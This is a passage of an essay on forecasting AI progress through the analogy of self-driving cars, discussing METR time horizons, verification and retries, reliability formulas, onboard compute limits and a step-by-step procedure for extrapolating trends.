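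METR's latest results partly support the broader warning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models keep improving exponentially when a computer can check the result, as in coding, but do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

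But AI became useful in software before it was dependable at everything. Newsroom America reports that a November 2026 METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is even roughly right, the delay between capability and use has been far shorter in software research than in driving.

### Why driving may be unusual

When Christiano conceded his bets in 2023, he argued that people were learning too much from self-driving cars. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, he wrote, because most minutes are easy and the main skill is avoiding mistakes in the rare hard ones. Most jobs are different. Software engineers can test and think about their code before anyone relies on it, whereas a driver has to make a long series of quick decisions without checking any of them.

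Checking can make an unreliable system very useful when it can discard a failed attempt and try again. Suppose an AI model solves a task in half of its attempts, and tests catch 95% of its failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 are correct and 25 are wrong but pass the tests, so about 95% of the accepted results are correct, and getting one takes about two attempts. Checking results afterwards doesn't help a car in the same way, because it cannot retry a junction after hitting someone.

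Partial automation also saves much more time in software than in driving. A person who supervises a car has to watch it for the whole journey, which takes as long as driving, but an engineer may need only an hour to review code that would have taken a week to write. A software company can therefore benefit from partial automation long before it is safe to remove the human.

This reply is weaker for work that nobody can check quickly, as METR's results on judgement suggest. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* similarly noted that users need a higher success rate when results are hard to verify or failure has serious consequences. Another reader pointed out that the horizon for 80% success had recently grown more slowly than the one for 50%. This may mean that reliability is lagging, though measurement noise could also explain the difference.

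How long such a lag lasts depends on the rate of progress. With a constant risk of failure, the formula for Tesla FSD's 50% horizon extends to any success rate p:

t = k ln(1/p),

where k is again the average time between failures. The 50% horizon is then 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, so a model that completes 40-hour tasks half of the time would complete 35-minute tasks 99% of the time. Closing that gap takes about six doublings. At one doubling every 20 months, METR's estimate for Tesla FSD, that is about ten years. At one every 3.6 months, it is less than two. Real tasks do not carry a constant risk, so these figures are only rough, but they show how the same gap in reliability can delay one technology by a decade and another by two years.

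Moravec's paradox is another reason for caution about the analogy. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that seeing and moving, which people do without effort, are hard to automate, while reasoning, which people find difficult, is comparatively easy to automate. Evolution has had far longer to refine perception than mathematical ability. Christiano concluded that driving might well be as hard to automate as engineering or science, so AI would not necessarily master it first. Progress since then supports his conclusion. In late 2026, AI models complete week-long software tasks, while driverless taxis still serve only certain areas.

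A car also has to carry its own computer. Suppose the computer uses 100 watts and a 55-kilowatt-hour battery lasts for ten hours of driving. The computer then uses about 2% of the battery. Ten times as much computing would use 18%, and a hundred times as much would need more energy than the battery holds. A language model in a data centre can use many chips and work on a problem for hours, but a car must react in a fraction of a second. This limit on computing probably slowed self-driving, since larger driving models make fewer errors. It was not decisive, because Waymo's cars, with the computers they already carry, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

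Christiano's last argument was that self-driving is a single case and should change estimates about AI only modestly. Farmer and Lafond's data support this on the rate of progress. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% a year and the cost of milk by 2%, so the pace of one technology is a poor guide to another. But Christiano thought the size of the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" did carry over, and that he had underestimated it in other areas of machine learning too. He still gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. In hindsight, he would have given his lost bet on self-driving about the same chance.

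### A procedure for extrapolating

A forecaster should begin by naming the measure, because a bad one can make the whole forecast wrong. If Waymo's distance between disengagements had kept doubling every 15 months, as it did from 2017 to 2020, it would have reached about 480,000 miles in 2025, 25 times what the company reported. The same measure would also have been too pessimistic about when the service could open. In November 2020, when Waymo had already opened to the public in Phoenix, the trend implied that disengagements would not become as rare as human drivers' police-reported crashes until early 2025.

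The next step is to find the threshold at which the technology becomes useful. An imaginary system that drives 20,000 miles between mistakes that would cause a police-reported crash would have to improve 15-fold to match human drivers, who drive about 300,000 miles between such mistakes. If the public demands that it be ten times as safe as human drivers, it would have to improve 150-fold. The threshold may be far lower where people can check the results.

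The forecaster can then estimate the rate on a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth is a straight line. If D is the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂(threshold ÷ current level).

With a doubling time of 20 months, the imaginary system matches human drivers in 6.5 years and becomes ten times as safe in 12. But doubling times estimated from Waymo's disengagements range from 15 months to four and a half years, depending on the period, so the 6.5 years would become anything from 5 to 18. If Farmer and Lafond's formula applies, about two-thirds of the expected squared error in a 6.5-year forecast based on three years of data comes from uncertainty about the rate.

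Equal steps on a logarithmic scale may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It did not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons, but found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some tenfold increases in miles between failures could likewise be easier than others, for example if one software fix removes several common mistakes.

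Before extrapolating a trend line, a forecaster should look for a successor technology that could end a plateau or make an apparent ceiling irrelevant, as jet engines did for the land-speed record. In self-driving, the obvious candidate is a single learned model that replaces many separate pieces of hand-written software. A successor that exists only in theory should widen the range of dates without moving the central forecast, because nobody knows when it will work.

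The last step is to add time for deployment. Waymo took more than five years to expand from its first public driverless service to ten metropolitan areas. Adding that time would move the central forecast for the imaginary system from 6.5 years to about 12. A later entrant might need less time, since Waymo added its most recent cities much faster than its first. An AI model that writes software needs no cars or depots and can reach millions of users within days, but a hospital or a bank may still take years to trust it with decisions that are hard to check.
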